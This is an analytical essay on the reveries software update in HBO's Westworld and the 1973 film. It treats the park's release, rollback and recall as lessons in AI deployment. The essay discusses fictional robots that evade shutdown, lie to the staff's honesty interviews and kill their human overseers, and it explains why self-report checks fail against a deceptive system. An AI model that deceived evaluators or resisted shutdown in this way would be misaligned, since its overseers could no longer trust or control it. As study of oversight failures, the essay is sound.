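# The reveries update in Westworld: a fictional account of an AI update with unexpected effects

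## The series, the park and its hosts

In the first season of *Westworld*, a 2016 HBO television drama, the founder of a theme park slips a small cosmetic addition into a software update for the park's lifelike robots. The addition is a class of idle gestures, called "reveries", that make the robots look a little more human. Soon a few of the updated robots begin to act strangely. One seizes up, another turns on his own gang, and a third vows revenge on the man who made him. The staff pull the affected robots out of the park, retire the worst case and find nothing wrong with another, a rancher's daughter named Dolores. At the end of the season, in an attack the founder himself planned, Dolores shoots him dead at a party, and she and other robots start killing the guests. The rest of this report gives away the rest of the season's plot.

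### What the park sells

Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created the series. The reveries storyline is in the first season, which HBO broadcast in ten episodes between October 2 and December 4, 2016. Three more seasons followed, the last in 2022, and the story eventually moved out of the park.

Westworld is a reconstruction of the American frontier that a corporation, Delos, runs for rich visitors. The staff call the park's robots hosts and its visitors guests. Guests pay heavily and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Westworld [tv]*, usually spend the visit having sex with hosts or killing them. The hosts' programming stops them from killing guests but lets them kill one another. Hosts with names normally appear to die in pain because guests prefer it.

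Each host plays a character in a daily script called its loop. Dolores's loop takes her into the town of Sweetwater, where she may run into her scripted sweetheart, a gunslinger host. She then returns home to a ranch that bandits are about to attack, and the next morning the loop starts over. Hosts can improvise a little within strict limits, since guests are unpredictable. A host must never understand that it lives in a game. If a guest talks about the world outside, any host within earshot stiffens and falls back on stock behavior.

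The park can repeat this every day because of the memory purge, a routine that removes a host's access to its past experiences between loops or roles. Technicians repair a damaged host underground and edit its memory, and the host resumes its part as if for the first time. Hosts also lose access to memories of their earlier roles. Maeve, who runs the saloon's brothel, wrongly believes she has done so for many years. The park had previously given her another life, in which she had a daughter.

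The park has an obvious commercial reason to purge hosts' memories, since every guest wants a fresh story. Murderboarding's fan blog post *The Original Westworld S1 E1* (2017) points to a second reason. Given what guests do to hosts, nobody wants to manage a traumatised host or one with a grudge, and the lawsuits would be expensive. This second reason matters more for the incident. The park had two safeguards on paper, but the ban on killing guests depended on the purge. As long as the purge worked, the ban hardly ever had to restrain a host with a motive to break it.

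### The people in the incident

Robert Ford co-founded the park, still writes code for the hosts decades later, and wrote the reveries. TV Fanatic's *Westworld Season 1 Episode 1 Review* (2016) interprets him as a man who cannot stop fiddling with his work, and his staff see him the same way. His partner, Arnold Weber, wanted the hosts to become conscious and, according to the fan-written Westworld Wiki, tried and failed to talk Ford out of opening the park. Dolores killed Arnold on his own orders about thirty-five years before the update, but the official story is that he died in an accident in the park.

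Two departments have to deal with the trouble. Bernard Lowe heads Behavior, which programs the hosts, and he traces the first faults to Ford's code. Elsie Hughes, a technician in his department, examines the new gestures with him and keeps investigating the glitches after others have lost interest. Theresa Cullen runs Quality Assurance (QA), which is responsible for safety and can order hosts out of the park. Bernard and Theresa are secretly lovers, which makes it harder for them to judge each other's work. Bernard is also a host himself, a copy of Arnold that Ford built, but he does not know this for most of the season.

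Charlotte Hale arrives in the sixth episode as the representative of the Delos board. The board wants to remove Ford but keep his research, so a faulty update is partly an opportunity for Hale.

The story centers on three hosts. Peter Abernathy, who plays Dolores's father, finds a photograph of the outside world that a guest has left behind. Instead of ignoring it, he breaks down, and the staff retire him. Dolores Abernathy, the oldest host still in operation, passes her examination and returns to the ranch, where a different host now plays her father. Maeve Millay begins to malfunction after an encounter with Dolores. By the middle of the season she is awake in the laboratories, where she bullies two technicians into changing her settings, including raising her general intelligence to the maximum.

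### Four terms from software

Much of the plot is software maintenance, and it is easier to follow with four of that trade's terms in hand.

An update replaces or adds to part of a program that people already use. With most updates, users can't reliably judge what the engineers changed from what they can see. For example, when a phone installs a new version of its operating system overnight, the owner might notice only rounder icons in the morning, though much of the underlying software may have changed.

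A staged release means giving an update to part of a population first, so that faults appear before everyone has it. The maker of a messaging app might send a new version to one phone in a hundred and watch the crash reports for a week before sending it to the rest. Similarly, only some of the park's hosts have the reveries when the first updated host breaks down. The method depends on faults appearing quickly. A crash on opening will appear in the first hour, but a slow memory leak may take a month to notice, and by then the new version is on every phone.

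A rollback returns a system to the version it ran before an update. If a bank's new app will not open, the bank can restore last week's version. But a rollback changes only the program, so if a faulty version sent a customer's rent twice, restoring the old one does not bring the money back.

A capability change alters what a system can do, rather than how often it does something it could already do. A spam filter that catches more junk than it did last month has become better at the same job. If an update also lets the filter reply to senders, that is a new capability, and the engineers' old tests, which only counted missed junk, will not detect problems with the replies. The reveries were introduced to the hosts as gestures, but the gestures draw on what TV Fanatic's reviewer called "memories that shouldn't exist", so a tester who watched only the hosts' hands and faces would have seen a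 cosmetic change.

### Michael Crichton's film of 1973

The series takes its park and the accident there from the 1973 film *Westworld*, written and directed by Michael Crichton, later the author of *Jurassic Park*. The film is set in Delos, a resort with three sections, Medieval World, Roman World and Western World, where guests pay $1,000 a day to live out scenes from old movies among robots. The guns have a sensor that keeps them from firing at a warm body. *Behind the Scenes on Westworld* (Lightman, 1973), an article in *American Cinematographer*, explains that every night technicians repair the robots guests have shot and return them to the park.

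Then the robots start to fail, and nobody knows why. In the film's dialogue, reproduced in Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)*, the chief supervisor tells a staff meeting that from opening day the resort had the breakdown rate its computers predicted, 0.3 malfunctions every twenty-four hours. About six weeks before the meeting, the rate in Roman World doubled within a week, and a larger share of the faults were in the robots' central mechanisms. The staff found and fixed a problem with humidity control, but the rate kept climbing, first in Medieval World and then in Western World. To the supervisor, this looks like "an infectious-disease process, spreading from one area to the next".

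A colleague finds it "difficult to believe in a disease of machinery". The supervisor answers that these machines are almost as complicated as living things, that other computers designed some of them, and that "we don't know exactly how they work".

Viewers today tend to take this exchange as a description of a computer virus. KQED's 2018 piece on the film treats that reading as obvious, and Jonathan Nolan, in an interview reprinted on Crichton's official website, credits Crichton with having described the concept. That is a fair tribute, but the supervisor only draws an analogy, and the film never confirms it. When a robot rattlesnake bites a guest, which its program forbids, the technicians find no damage, tampering or other clue. Writers outside the film have offered different explanations. The synopsis on Crichton's website blames a programming error. In Lightman's account, the Gunslinger,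 the robot who becomes the film's killer, picks up the guests' pleasure in shooting him and acquires an urge to shoot back.

After the snake bite, one staff member wants to close the resort for a month, but another thinks that rash. Someone proposes a compromise in which the resort would announce that it is overbooked, admit no new guests, and look after the ones already there. Washington State University's summary of the film says the scientists simply decide to ignore the trouble signs, which is a little unfair. The cover story about overbooking shows that they saw the danger, but they persuaded themselves that they could keep the remaining guests safe while the fault was still unexplained. Later a servant robot built for sex refuses a guest, and the technicians again find nothing wrong. One of them asks whether the resort will close now, and the answer is no, because the directors feel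 that closing "would hurt tourist confidence".

Routine work continues in the meantime, including some that more cautious managers would have stopped. While repairing the Gunslinger after another of his deaths, the technicians also fit new infrared vision and sharpen his hearing. These upgrades add to his capabilities at a time when the park's machines are failing for unknown reasons. He later uses the infrared vision to hunt a guest.

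The final breakdown begins when a robot knight kills a man in a sword fight. The controllers order a shutdown, but the robots do not respond. As a last resort, the controllers cut the power, but the robots keep running on stored charge, some for as long as twelve hours. The controllers then find that the relays have frozen and they cannot restore the power. The control room's doors are electric, so they are trapped inside and suffocate.

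### What Crichton said he meant

Crichton's own statements support a narrower reading of Westworld than the common one, that his real target was corporate greed. In *Michael Crichton*, a 1985 interview in the home-computing magazine Compute!, he complained that everyone remembers the robot running amok and forgets the scene in which people discuss whether to shut the resort. "I think the movie was as much about that decision as anything," he said, adding that the people making the decision "just didn't think it was really going to happen". He also rejected the idea that technology is an outside enemy. He argued that people make it, and that when they think egotistically or foolishly, their machines have the same faults.

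Crichton does not mention greed in the 1985 interview. He describes a failure of imagination, in which people who could have closed the resort did not believe in the danger. A viewer can still reasonably find a story about greed in the film, given the price of a visit and the directors' worry about tourists. But the directors never appear, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction judges the resort's builders "incompetent rather than hubristic". The greed reading is arguable as an interpretation, but attributing it to Crichton requires a better source than this interview.

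Crichton's 1985 account of the idea's origin should also be treated with caution, since it came twelve years after the film. In 1973 he had told Lightman that the idea grew out of seeing astronauts train to be as predictable as machines and a mechanical Abraham Lincoln at Disneyland deliver the Gettysburg Address. He wanted to play with a situation in which the line between person and machine blurs. Elsewhere, in a remark that AAEblog quotes, he said that the film "was not intended to be profound" and that the goal was entertainment. On the *Westworld* page of his official website, Crichton admits that he usually doesn't know where his ideas come from and invents stories to explain them.

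Nolan and Joy kept the film's resort, its nightly repairs and its managers' reluctance to close. They shifted the audience's sympathy to the hosts. The relentless killer in black, a robot in the 1973 film, is a human guest in the 2016 series, and the hosts are now the ones with something to fear. They also made a person responsible for the malfunction. The film has no character like Ford, and its supervisors can only compare breakdown rates for a fault with no apparent source. In the series, Bernard can identify the update that caused the problem and ask Ford, who wrote it.

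## How the update reopened erased memories

Viewers first see a reverie in a laboratory, where Bernard and Elsie are watching Clementine, a host who plays a sex worker in Maeve's saloon. She sits naked and idle on a stool, then touches the edge of her mouth with a fingertip. Kathryn Trammell, in her recap of the first episode, writes that Clementine does this "as if remembering a kiss". Elsie sees that the movement is not standard. Bernard tells her that it is one of Ford's reveries. The old gestures were generic, but Ford has tied each of the new ones to a specific memory.

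This puzzles Elsie, because the purge should have made those memories inaccessible. According to the Westworld Wiki, Bernard answers that the purge does not overwrite the old experiences, and that Ford has found a way for the gestures to reach them, "like a subconscious". He adds that tiny things like this make guests fall in love with the hosts. When he leaves the room for a call, Elsie leans over and kisses Clementine, who does not respond. Bernard's answer should have worried them both, but the gesture had charmed them.

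For example, a guest kisses Clementine during one of her loops, and she stores the experience. At the end of the loop, the purge removes her access to the memory but leaves the record in place. Later, while she is idle, the gesture code reads the record and selects a movement to suit it, and she touches her finger to her lip as if she remembered the kiss. The scene never reveals which memory the code has found, but a kiss is a fair guess given Clementine's job.

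Recaps disagree about whether the memories had already been purged. Murderboarding describes them as memories that "haven't been purged yet", which would make the reveries much less powerful. Clementine could remember a kiss from noon until evening, but the next purge would erase it, so nothing would carry over from one loop to the next. The rest of the season only makes sense if the update reached purged memories, as the Wiki says, because one of the affected hosts recovers a role he last played more than ten years earlier.

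### Deleting a file

The same distinction between purging and overwriting applies to ordinary computers. Suppose a disk stores a four-megabyte photograph as a thousand blocks of four kilobytes each. An index on the disk lists the photograph's name and the blocks that hold it. When the owner deletes the photograph, the computer usually removes the index entry and marks the blocks as free. It doesn't clear them, since that would take time and the next file to use the space will replace their contents anyway. Until then, the whole photograph is still on the disk, but the owner can't see it because the photo viewer uses the index to find pictures.

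A recovery program ignores the index and reads the disk block by block. JPEG photographs all begin with the same few bytes, so when the program finds them, it copies what follows. If no other file has overwritten the photograph's blocks, the program recovers the whole picture. If a new document has overwritten the second half of them, the program may recover the top half of the picture with nonsense underneath.

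The park's purge is like removing a file's index entry, and the reveries are like the recovery program. The park could also have overwritten the memories on purpose, as careful computer owners do with deleted data. Many solid-state drives clear deleted blocks soon after deletion, and recovery from them often fails. If the park had cleared its hosts' memories this way, Ford's gestures would have had no memories to draw on.

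Only part of this comparison comes from the series. Bernard distinguishes between purging a memory and overwriting it, and he takes the word "overwriting" from data storage. But he never mentions a disk or an index, and his only comparison is with the subconscious. The computing example is also incomplete, because a person can close a recovery program after looking at what it finds, while the gesture code runs all day inside the host's mind and the host has to live with whatever it finds.

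### More than a gesture

Ford could have added the gestures without giving the hosts access to their memories. The gesture code could have read an old record, chosen a movement and passed on only the movement. Clementine would still touch her lip, but she would have no idea why. An engineer would expect this design from Bernard's word "subconscious".

The hosts later talk about what they remember and plan around it, so the information that the gesture code read must also have become available to the rest of their minds. The series never explains how. Perhaps Ford's code opened a route that other processes could also use, or perhaps the hosts noticed their own gestures and worked out the memories behind them.

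In *The maze wasn't made for you*, a journal article on consciousness in the series, Favard writes that the update triggers subtle gestures by letting the hosts slowly reach their memories and even their previous "builds", the staff's word for earlier versions of a host, including the roles it used to play. This, Favard writes, unlocks the trauma of thirty years. The article also borrows the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness, which is having information available for use, for instance in speech or in deciding what to do, and phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Viewers disagree about whether the hosts have phenomenal consciousness, but the capability change concerns only access consciousness. Whether or not Clementine feels anything, the update made her past available to her speech and decisions, which it hadn't been before.

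In practice, a host with the old software could learn only from the events of a single day. A host who can also compare days may notice that the bandits come to the ranch at dusk, that a stranger in black has been there before, or that she has already died.

### The first breakdowns

The first host to fail in front of guests shows no sign of remembering anything. Sheriff Pickett is leading a married couple, Craig and Lori, in pursuit of the outlaw Hector Escaton when they find a body on the trail. A fly lands on Pickett's cheek. He begins to repeat himself, his face goes slack and twitches as if he were having a stroke, and then he stops moving. The couple leave him standing there and ride back.

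Wyrd Smythe, a blogger, wonders whether Pickett wants to swat the fly and can't, because his rules forbid him to harm a living thing. Nothing in the episode confirms this, and on the same day a fly walks across the eye of Teddy, Dolores's scripted sweetheart, and he doesn't flinch. Pickett could also be showing an old fault, since Ford tells Bernard that the earliest hosts gave themselves away by repeating themselves. Of all the cases, Pickett's is the weakest evidence for the memory mechanism, because he gave no clue to what he might have been remembering when he seized up.

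Walter, a bandit, is more informative. That night he shoots up a cantina, kills at least six hosts and his own partner, Rebus, and pours milk over the bodies. He has been shot several times himself, and the milk he drinks runs out of a hole in his chest. He tells two guests cowering on the floor that the milk is not for them and leaves them alone. He also speaks to someone called Arnold, who isn't there, and says that he isn't going to die this time. Smythe and the Wiki transcribe the line slightly differently, but both include "this time", which matters because a host whose purge had worked would not know of any other time.

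Elsie explains that Walter and Rebus should fight each other only when a guest takes them into the High Sierra storyline, and that Walter always loses. Bernard remarks that Walter must have grown tired of it. Trammell goes further and says that Walter "obviously remembered" his earlier deaths and wanted revenge. This is a guess based on the first episode, but the third episode supports it. Elsie checks Walter's history and finds that the hosts he shot had killed him in earlier storylines, while he spared others who had not, a pattern that random corruption would be unlikely to produce.

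### Peter Abernathy's former roles

Peter follows his script until he brings the cattle in one evening and sees a color photograph sticking out of the dirt. It shows a young woman smiling in front of the lights of a modern city. When he shows it to Dolores, she gives the stock reply, "Doesn't look like anything to me," and goes in to help with supper. Peter stays on the porch with the photograph all night. In the morning he tells her he has a question he isn't supposed to ask. He quotes *The Tempest*, "Hell is empty and all the devils are here," and begs her to leave.

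When Ford questions him in the laboratory, Peter switches between the gentle rancher and a much more frightening man, who promises revenge on his maker in lines from *King Lear* and *Henry IV*. Bernard checks the record and finds that Peter has played Dolores's father for ten years. Before that he was a sheriff, and before that the Professor, the leader of a desert cult in a horror story called The Dinner Party, who liked to quote Shakespeare, John Donne and Gertrude Stein. Bernard concludes that the reveries are letting Peter reach "fragments of prior builds", which Ford describes as their old work coming back to haunt them.

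That accounts for the quotations, but Peter also says things that aren't from any script. While he is speaking as the rancher, he becomes frantic about what people do to Dolores and the need to get her out. His wish to protect her is programmed, and he lists it for Ford as one of his drives. But he can only know what happens to her from experience, from ten years of evenings at the ranch that he should not be able to remember after the purge.

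So Peter has recovered old roles as well as old experiences, though Bernard had told Elsie only about experiences. Peter combines the two, using a cult leader's vocabulary against the men he blames for hurting his daughter. Bernard is right when he says that his department didn't program this behavior, although it had written most of the words for a different character.

### Dolores and Teddy relive their wounds

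Teddy's symptom is so slight that the staff miss it. In the first episode, a bandit shoots him dead in the street, and when he next wakes on the train, he rubs the spot where the bullet entered. Smythe points out that Teddy showed no such discomfort after the Man in Black, a guest, shot him earlier in the episode.

This comes closer to what Ford designed than any other odd behavior in the episode. It is a small, lifelike gesture that draws on a specific memory, but the memory is of being killed. Ford's gestures can draw only on what the hosts have been through, and for a host like Teddy that includes a great deal of violence. Even a version of the update with no faults would have brought back some memories of that violence.

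Dolores changes more slowly. At the end of the first episode she kills a fly that has landed on her neck, though earlier she had let one crawl over her open eye. In the third episode bandits attack the ranch again, and one of them drags her into the barn. For a moment she sees the Man in Black in his place. Earlier that day she had been unable to fire a gun, but now she shoots the bandit. As she flees, another man shoots her in the stomach, and she looks down at the blood. Then the picture jumps to before the man has fired, her wound is gone, and this time she gets away.

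In the eighth episode, Felix, one of the technicians who repair the hosts, explains that their memories are so overpowering because they recall events perfectly and relive them, while people remember the details only hazily. If that is what happens outside the barn, Dolores relives an earlier death for a second or two and then acts differently, rather than calmly working out that the man will shoot. She is still learning from a previous loop, which the purge was meant to prevent.

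The scene is hard to use as evidence, however, because the editing runs two periods together. Dolores flees to the camp of a guest named William, and later episodes reveal that her journey with him took place about thirty years before the rest of the story. A viewer therefore can't be sure how much of the escape happens after Ford's update.

Her best description of what is happening to her is open to a similar doubt. In a passage of the fourth episode that IMDb quotes, she tells a questioner that she feels "spaces opening up inside of me", like unexplored rooms in a building. IMDb lists the questioner as Bernard, but later episodes suggest that he is Arnold, whom Bernard exactly resembles, and that the conversation is decades old. When he asks whether the staff wrote the line for her, she says they did in part, and that she adapted it from a scripted dialogue about love.

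### Maeve finds proof

Maeve's trouble begins with what Jezebel's *In Westworld, We Watch Hosts Discover Their Own Trauma* calls "alarming flashbacks". She sees a homestead, a little girl who was her daughter in a former role, and a man coming to kill them both. Her work in the saloon suffers, and the staff notice this before they know about the visions.

During a nightmare, Maeve counts down from three, a trick she has recommended to Clementine for waking from bad dreams. She wakes on a table while Felix and his colleague Sylvester are operating on her abdomen. She threatens them with a scalpel, runs, and finds a room where workers are hosing down a heap of dead hosts, including Teddy. The technicians catch her and argue over whether Felix had put her in sleep mode. If he hadn't, human error could explain why she woke, even without the reveries. Either way, she has now seen a place that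 appears in no storyline, and the technicians rely on the purge to make her forget it.

In the fourth episode, Maeve remembers being shot in the stomach and masked figures bending over her, but when she looks for the wound, her skin is smooth. She draws one of the figures and goes to hide the drawing under a loose floorboard, where she finds a pile of drawings of the same figure. She has drawn and hidden it before, probably many times, and forgotten each time.

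The purge erased her memories but left what she had hidden under the floor of her room. Favard describes a more deliberate way of keeping memories outside the mind in *Person of Interest*, an earlier series by Jonathan Nolan. An artificial intelligence has to delete its own identity every midnight because its maker is afraid of what it might become. It secretly buys a company and employs people to copy its memories onto paper and type them back in the next day.

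Maeve still isn't sure she is sane, so she makes Hector help her cut into the unmarked skin of her belly. They find a bullet that the technicians left inside when they healed the wound. They had healed it so well that her memory of being shot seemed false.

After finding the bullet and the drawings, Maeve no longer needs the gesture code to notice that something is wrong. If the park removed the reveries that evening, the bullet and the drawings would still be there, along with anything she had concluded from them, at least until the next purge. Her more spectacular powers later in the season come from deliberate changes to her code rather than from the reveries.

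### A line from *Romeo and Juliet*

"These violent delights have violent ends" is Friar Laurence's warning to Romeo shortly before marrying him to Juliet. Peter whispers it to Dolores on the porch. She repeats it to Ashley Stubbs, who leads QA's security teams, and says she doesn't know what it means. A flash of memory shows Peter still whispering after the quotation, so viewers don't hear his whole message. In the second episode, Dolores stops in front of Maeve in the street and repeats the line. Wikipedia's article *Chestnut (Westworld)* says this "triggers" Maeve's visions of her daughter. In the last episode, a flashback shows Arnold saying the same words to Dolores just before she shoots him.

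Many viewers have concluded that the line is a voice command that wakes any host who hears it. The series does have voice commands to compare it with. When Ford proposes a toast to a "deep and dreamless slumber", Old Bill, one of the first hosts, freezes with the glass halfway to his mouth. When Elsie uses the same phrase on Dolores, who is weeping over Teddy's body, Dolores collapses. The staff use this command routinely, and it works immediately.

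The Shakespeare line is far less dependable. After Peter whispers it, Dolores rides into town to fetch a doctor, as a frightened daughter might without any command. Maeve already complains of feeling out of sorts in the first episode, before Dolores has spoken to her. Smythe wonders whether the cause was an infection that the staff later find in her, which would have nothing to do with memory. No character in the first season calls the line a command or finds any code that responds to it.

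The line could be another fragment of Peter's old role as the Professor, who was fond of Shakespeare. Peter would then have used it as a warning, and his daughter passed it on. But it would be quite a coincidence for him to use the same words that Arnold had spoken to Dolores before she killed him. The first season shows the line passing from host to host and trouble following it, but never establishes that the line causes the trouble. "Triggers" is a reasonable interpretation of the scene in the street, stated as fact.

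According to *Shakespeare's Humanizing Language in Films and TV Series*, the series uses viewers' recognition of Shakespeare. Many viewers know how *Romeo and Juliet* ends and hear a threat in the line, while Dolores recites it without understanding it.

If the line were a real trigger, it would have made the park's problem much worse, because the staff could check which hosts had installed a bad update but would have no list of those that had overheard a sentence. The malfunction could have spread from host to host, much like the infectious disease to which the supervisor in Crichton's film compared his robots' breakdowns.

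### Who had the update, and where the memories were

Nobody in the season lists the hosts who received the reveries. Bernard says that about ten percent of the hosts, some 200, have the update, and Smythe works out from this that the park must have about 2,000. Clementine is certainly one of the 200. After Walter's rampage, Bernard accepts that the update is to blame for both Walter and Pickett, and he later blames it for Peter too. The staff question Dolores during the recall, but this doesn't show that she had the update, since they would have wanted to talk to her anyway after she watched her father break down. According to the Westworld Wiki, Arnold had given her a reveries update of his own before the park opened, so her access to old memories may not have begun with Ford's update.

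The season never makes clear whether Maeve had the update. In the seventh episode, according to TVmaze's *Trompe L'Oeil Recap*, Theresa says that her team has rolled the hosts back, yet Maeve has kept remembering. Perhaps the rollback missed her, or perhaps she never had the new gestures and something else woke her. Hosts may also not need the code once it has recovered a memory, just as removing a recovery program from a computer does not remove the photographs it has already saved.

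Peter's interview offers a little support for that last idea. Ford tells him to return to his "previous configuration", which an earlier version of the Westworld Wiki page calls a "save point", and he goes back to being the mild rancher. A few sentences later he is panicking about Dolores again. If that configuration was older than the update, he could access the memories even without the new software, but the episode doesn't give the configuration's date.

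It is also unclear how so much survived. A Cinema St. Louis review of a second-season episode notes that Dolores can recall memories that the park has presumably "deleted and overwritten hundreds of times". Thirty years of daily loops is nearly 11,000 days. If the hosts reused storage as a computer disk does, much of the oldest material should have been lost and the rest left in fragments. Stubbs also says that the staff have repaired Dolores so often that she is practically brand new, and the first season never explains which part of her could have held the memories through those repairs. The simplest explanation is that the park kept everything. In that case, Bernard was too cautious when he told Elsie that the memories had not been overwritten, because the park would never have overwritten them.

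Peter played his part without trouble until he found the photograph, so the update alone did not break him. Apparently the photograph alone did not either, since Dolores looked at it and saw nothing. The combination could explain the change in Peter only if Dolores did not have the update, because sheS saw the same photograph and then went in to make supper. Smythe is struck by how little of the photograph was showing above the dirt and says it was almost as if someone had programmed Peter to find it. The staff search the ranch that night and collect the photograph, but they can learn from it only what Peter was looking at when he changed.

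## Testing, recall and clearance of the updated hosts

When the park's staff searched the ranch at night, they had known for more than a day that the update might be faulty. Smythe counts four days in the first episode. Sheriff Pickett breaks down on the second day, and Walter attacks the cantina that night. The staff recall the updated hosts on the third day, and Dolores is back on her porch on the fourth morning. The park declared most of the hosts safe less than forty-eight hours after its first public fault.

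Software companies normally guard against bad updates with a few routine controls. A second engineer reads every change before it enters a release, and the company tests the finished release where it can't hurt customers. Before starting a staged release, the company writes down which results will make it stop. The park staged its release, but Ford's gestures went into it without the earlier checks.

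### Ford's late addition

Murderboarding describes the reveries as something somebody slipped into the latest code at the last minute. Fandom's Westworld Wiki page on the first episode, *The Original*, calls them Ford's "unofficial addition" to the update. No scene shows him adding them. He may have been able to write to the release directly, or Bernard may have seen the new code and let it through because it was Ford's. The evidence that nobody reviewed the code is indirect but fairly strong. Elsie works in Behavior but learns of the change only after the release, when she sees Clementine's new gesture, and Theresa thinks the faulty code is Bernard's.

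A reviewer could have caught the problem without foreseeing a massacre, by asking why code that moves a host's fingers had to read memories that the park had purged. Elsie comes close to asking this in the laboratory, but by then the code is already running in hosts in the park.

The timing also weakens any tests that Behavior had run. If the department tested the update for a month and Ford added the gestures on the last evening, the month's results applied to software that no host in the park was running. A late change has to be retested however small it looks, and people are most tempted to skip retesting when the change looks cosmetic.

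Theresa is uneasy before anything has gone wrong in front of guests. When an alarm reports unscheduled activity on a lower level, she sends an armed team and mentions the recent update and the chance of a critical failure. The cause is Ford, who is drinking with Old Bill. Bernard tells her that the park has not had a critical failure in over thirty years. But the hosts were running the old software during that time, so the record is weak evidence of how they will behave with the new one.

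### A tenth of the hosts

The staged release was the best part of the park's procedure. The update went to about 200 hosts, so roughly 90% of the population still ran the old version. This limited the damage and gave the staff a group to compare with the updated hosts.

Updating only some of the hosts did little to protect the park's 1,400 guests, because they moved around. Suppose that a tenth of the hosts in every part of the park had the update and that each guest dealt with twenty hosts in a day. The chance that all twenty ran the old software would be 0.9^20, or about 12%, so about 88% of guests, more than 1,200 people, would have met at least one updated host. If the park had instead updated the same number of hosts in one small area and closed it to guests, it would have put no guests at risk.

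The choice of hosts also made the update hard to withdraw. Lee Sizemore, who writes the park's storylines, says the park sells a hundred interconnected narratives. The story adjusts if the staff pull one character, but he expects a disaster if they pull 200 at once, which is an average of two per narrative. Sizemore's complaint is self-interested, but the release plan did have a fault. If the updated hosts had all belonged to a few storylines, Theresa could have closed those and left the rest of the park alone.

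### Who wanted the rollback

Summaries of the episode differ on what Bernard asked for. In some, he wants to leave the updated hosts in place while his department studies the fault, and in others he offers to roll them back. The later, fuller version of the Fandom page resolves most of this discrepancy by describing two conversations in which Bernard and Theresa take different positions.

The first takes place in the laboratory, over the open skull of Sheriff Pickett. Theresa asks whether the update is to blame. Bernard hasn't finished his diagnostics and neither confirms it nor rules it out. She wants to recall the updated hosts and roll back the update. Sizemore objects, and she points out that guests interrupt his stories all the time. "When they want to," he says. She asks Bernard whether the guests are in danger. Bernard answers that the sheriff's core code is intact and that the host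 "literally couldn't hurt a fly." She agrees to let him finish the diagnostics before anyone acts.

Theresa had asked the right question, but Bernard's answer was too narrow. He had examined only one of the updated hosts and found its ban on harm intact. He could not infer from this how the gestures were affecting the hosts' memories.

At the cantina that night, Bernard accepts that the update is the problem. He now offers to roll the hosts back, clean them up and return them to service, but this time Theresa refuses. She says hosts are supposed to keep to their loops with minor deviations, and this is not minor. She orders Stubbs to pull and examine every updated host and decommission the faulty ones. An earlier version of the Fandom page has Theresa asking for the rollback here too. The later version is still a fan's retelling, but it is probably right, since the staff go on to do what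 she orders in it.

Her order to examine the hosts was better than his offer to roll back the update, because a rollback alone would have changed their software without showing anyone what they had already remembered. But the hosts still needed the rollback as well, and the recall scenes never show anyone removing the gestures.

On the evening after he fights the recall, Sizemore tells Theresa that he opposes the update, that the hosts are already too lifelike, and that he would like to roll the updates back. He agrees with her about the software and objects to the recall only because of the disruption.

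The park could have avoided much of the argument by deciding beforehand to pull all 200 updated hosts if one failed in front of guests and Behavior couldn't promptly explain it. The recall would then have begun when the sheriff malfunctioned. Instead, three people with different interests debated a recall after the fault had appeared, and they chose the option that disrupted the park least. Within hours, Walter went on his rampage with two guests in the room. Theresa then acted quickly, and Sizemore brought forward a bandit attack on Sweetwater as cover for the recall.

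### What a smaller trial might have found

Bernard linked the visible failures of three hosts, Pickett, Walter and Peter, to the update. They were 1.5% of the 200 updated hosts. If each updated host had a 1.5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a trial on 20 hosts away from the guests would have shown at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.985^20, or about 26%. A trial of 100 hosts would have raised this to about 78%. To reach 95%, the park would have needed to test 199 hosts, almost as many as it released among the guests.

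A small trial could have missed the problem. Even if one in eight updated hosts had been faulty, all 20 hosts in a trial would have passed about 7% of the time.

The assumption of independence overstates how well the trial could detect faults. Walter shot hosts who had killed him in earlier storylines, and Peter changed after he found a photograph. If a fault requires both a particular memory and a trigger, 100 hosts standing in a quiet laboratory might all behave normally. A useful trial would have run the hosts through their usual storylines for long enough to meet others who had harmed them before.

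The 1.5% also counts only the failures that somebody noticed. If the staff caught half of the faulty hosts, the true rate was 3%, and if they caught one in ten, it was 15%, or about 30 of the 200 hosts. The season doesn't show what share they caught. Almost any examiner would miss a symptom like Teddy's, a hand rubbing an old wound. The true rate could also be lower than 1.5%, because Pickett's seizure may have been an old fault unrelated to the update.

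### The policy on breached hosts

After the recall, Bernard tells Theresa that most of the hosts are checking out fine, with Peter the clear exception. Theresa tells Ford that, under the policy, Peter needs to be "put down" if he breached.

Smythe wonders what "breached" means, and whether the staff know that hosts sometimes become sentient. Nobody in the scene defines the word. Still, the park had set a rule in advance, and Theresa was ready to apply it to a host who had just become very interesting to the man who built him.

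The rule was flawed because it applied to individual hosts. Under it, the staff retired Peter and returned other hosts with the same update. Under a stopping rule for the release, they would have treated Peter's breakdown as evidence about all 200 updated hosts, including those that had passed.

Retiring a host quickly can also destroy evidence. Ford sensibly suggests, whatever his motives, finding out why Peter failed before deciding anything. His questions bring out Peter's former roles, which the routine diagnostics had not explained. Afterwards, the technicians Sylvester and Felix put a small drill up Peter's nose in what looks very much like a lobotomy. Although the park has a strict rule for removing dangerous hosts, its cold storage is a leaking basement where the cooling failed weeks ago. Bernard and an armed team take Peter and Walter there, where rows of retired hosts stand in the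 dark.

### Dolores's interview

While Ford questions Peter, Stubbs questions Dolores in another room. She wakes in a panic, still bloody from Teddy's death. Stubbs has a programmer switch off Dolores's emotions and tells her to drop her accent. She believes she is in a dream. He tells her there is nothing to be afraid of "as long as you answer my questions correctly."

That is a poor way to begin a test of honesty, because it tells Dolores that some answers are correct and that she has something to fear from giving the others. Stubbs asks whether she has ever questioned the nature of her reality. She says no, and says she saw nothing odd in the photograph. When he asks what her father, Peter, whispered, she says he told her not to tell anyone. Stubbs promises to keep the secret, and she gives him the line from *Romeo and Juliet* but not whatever Peter whispered after it.

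Stubbs then asks whether she has ever lied to the staff, and she says "No" at once. Mode's *westworld lines*, a table of dialogue from the series, gives his last question as "Would you ever hurt a living thing?" She answers, "No. Of course not," which satisfies him.

Suppose that ten of the 200 recalled hosts had become able to lie to the staff. When Stubbs asks whether they have ever lied, the 190 honest hosts truthfully say no, and the ten liars also say no because they want to go home. He clears all 200, and 5% of them are still liars. An answer that honest and dishonest hosts give equally often can't help him tell them apart.

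His best defense is that hosts obey commands. If a sentence can switch off Dolores's feelings, perhaps her programming also forces her to answer truthfully. But the interview would then be reliable only while that part of her programming worked, and the staff were examining her because they feared that the update or her father's breakdown had changed it. The Week's *Westworld recap* also points to a conversation in the second episode in which Maeve and Teddy show that some hosts knowingly put on an act for the guests. Such a host already knows how to deceive, so an update would only have to lead it to deceive the staff as well.

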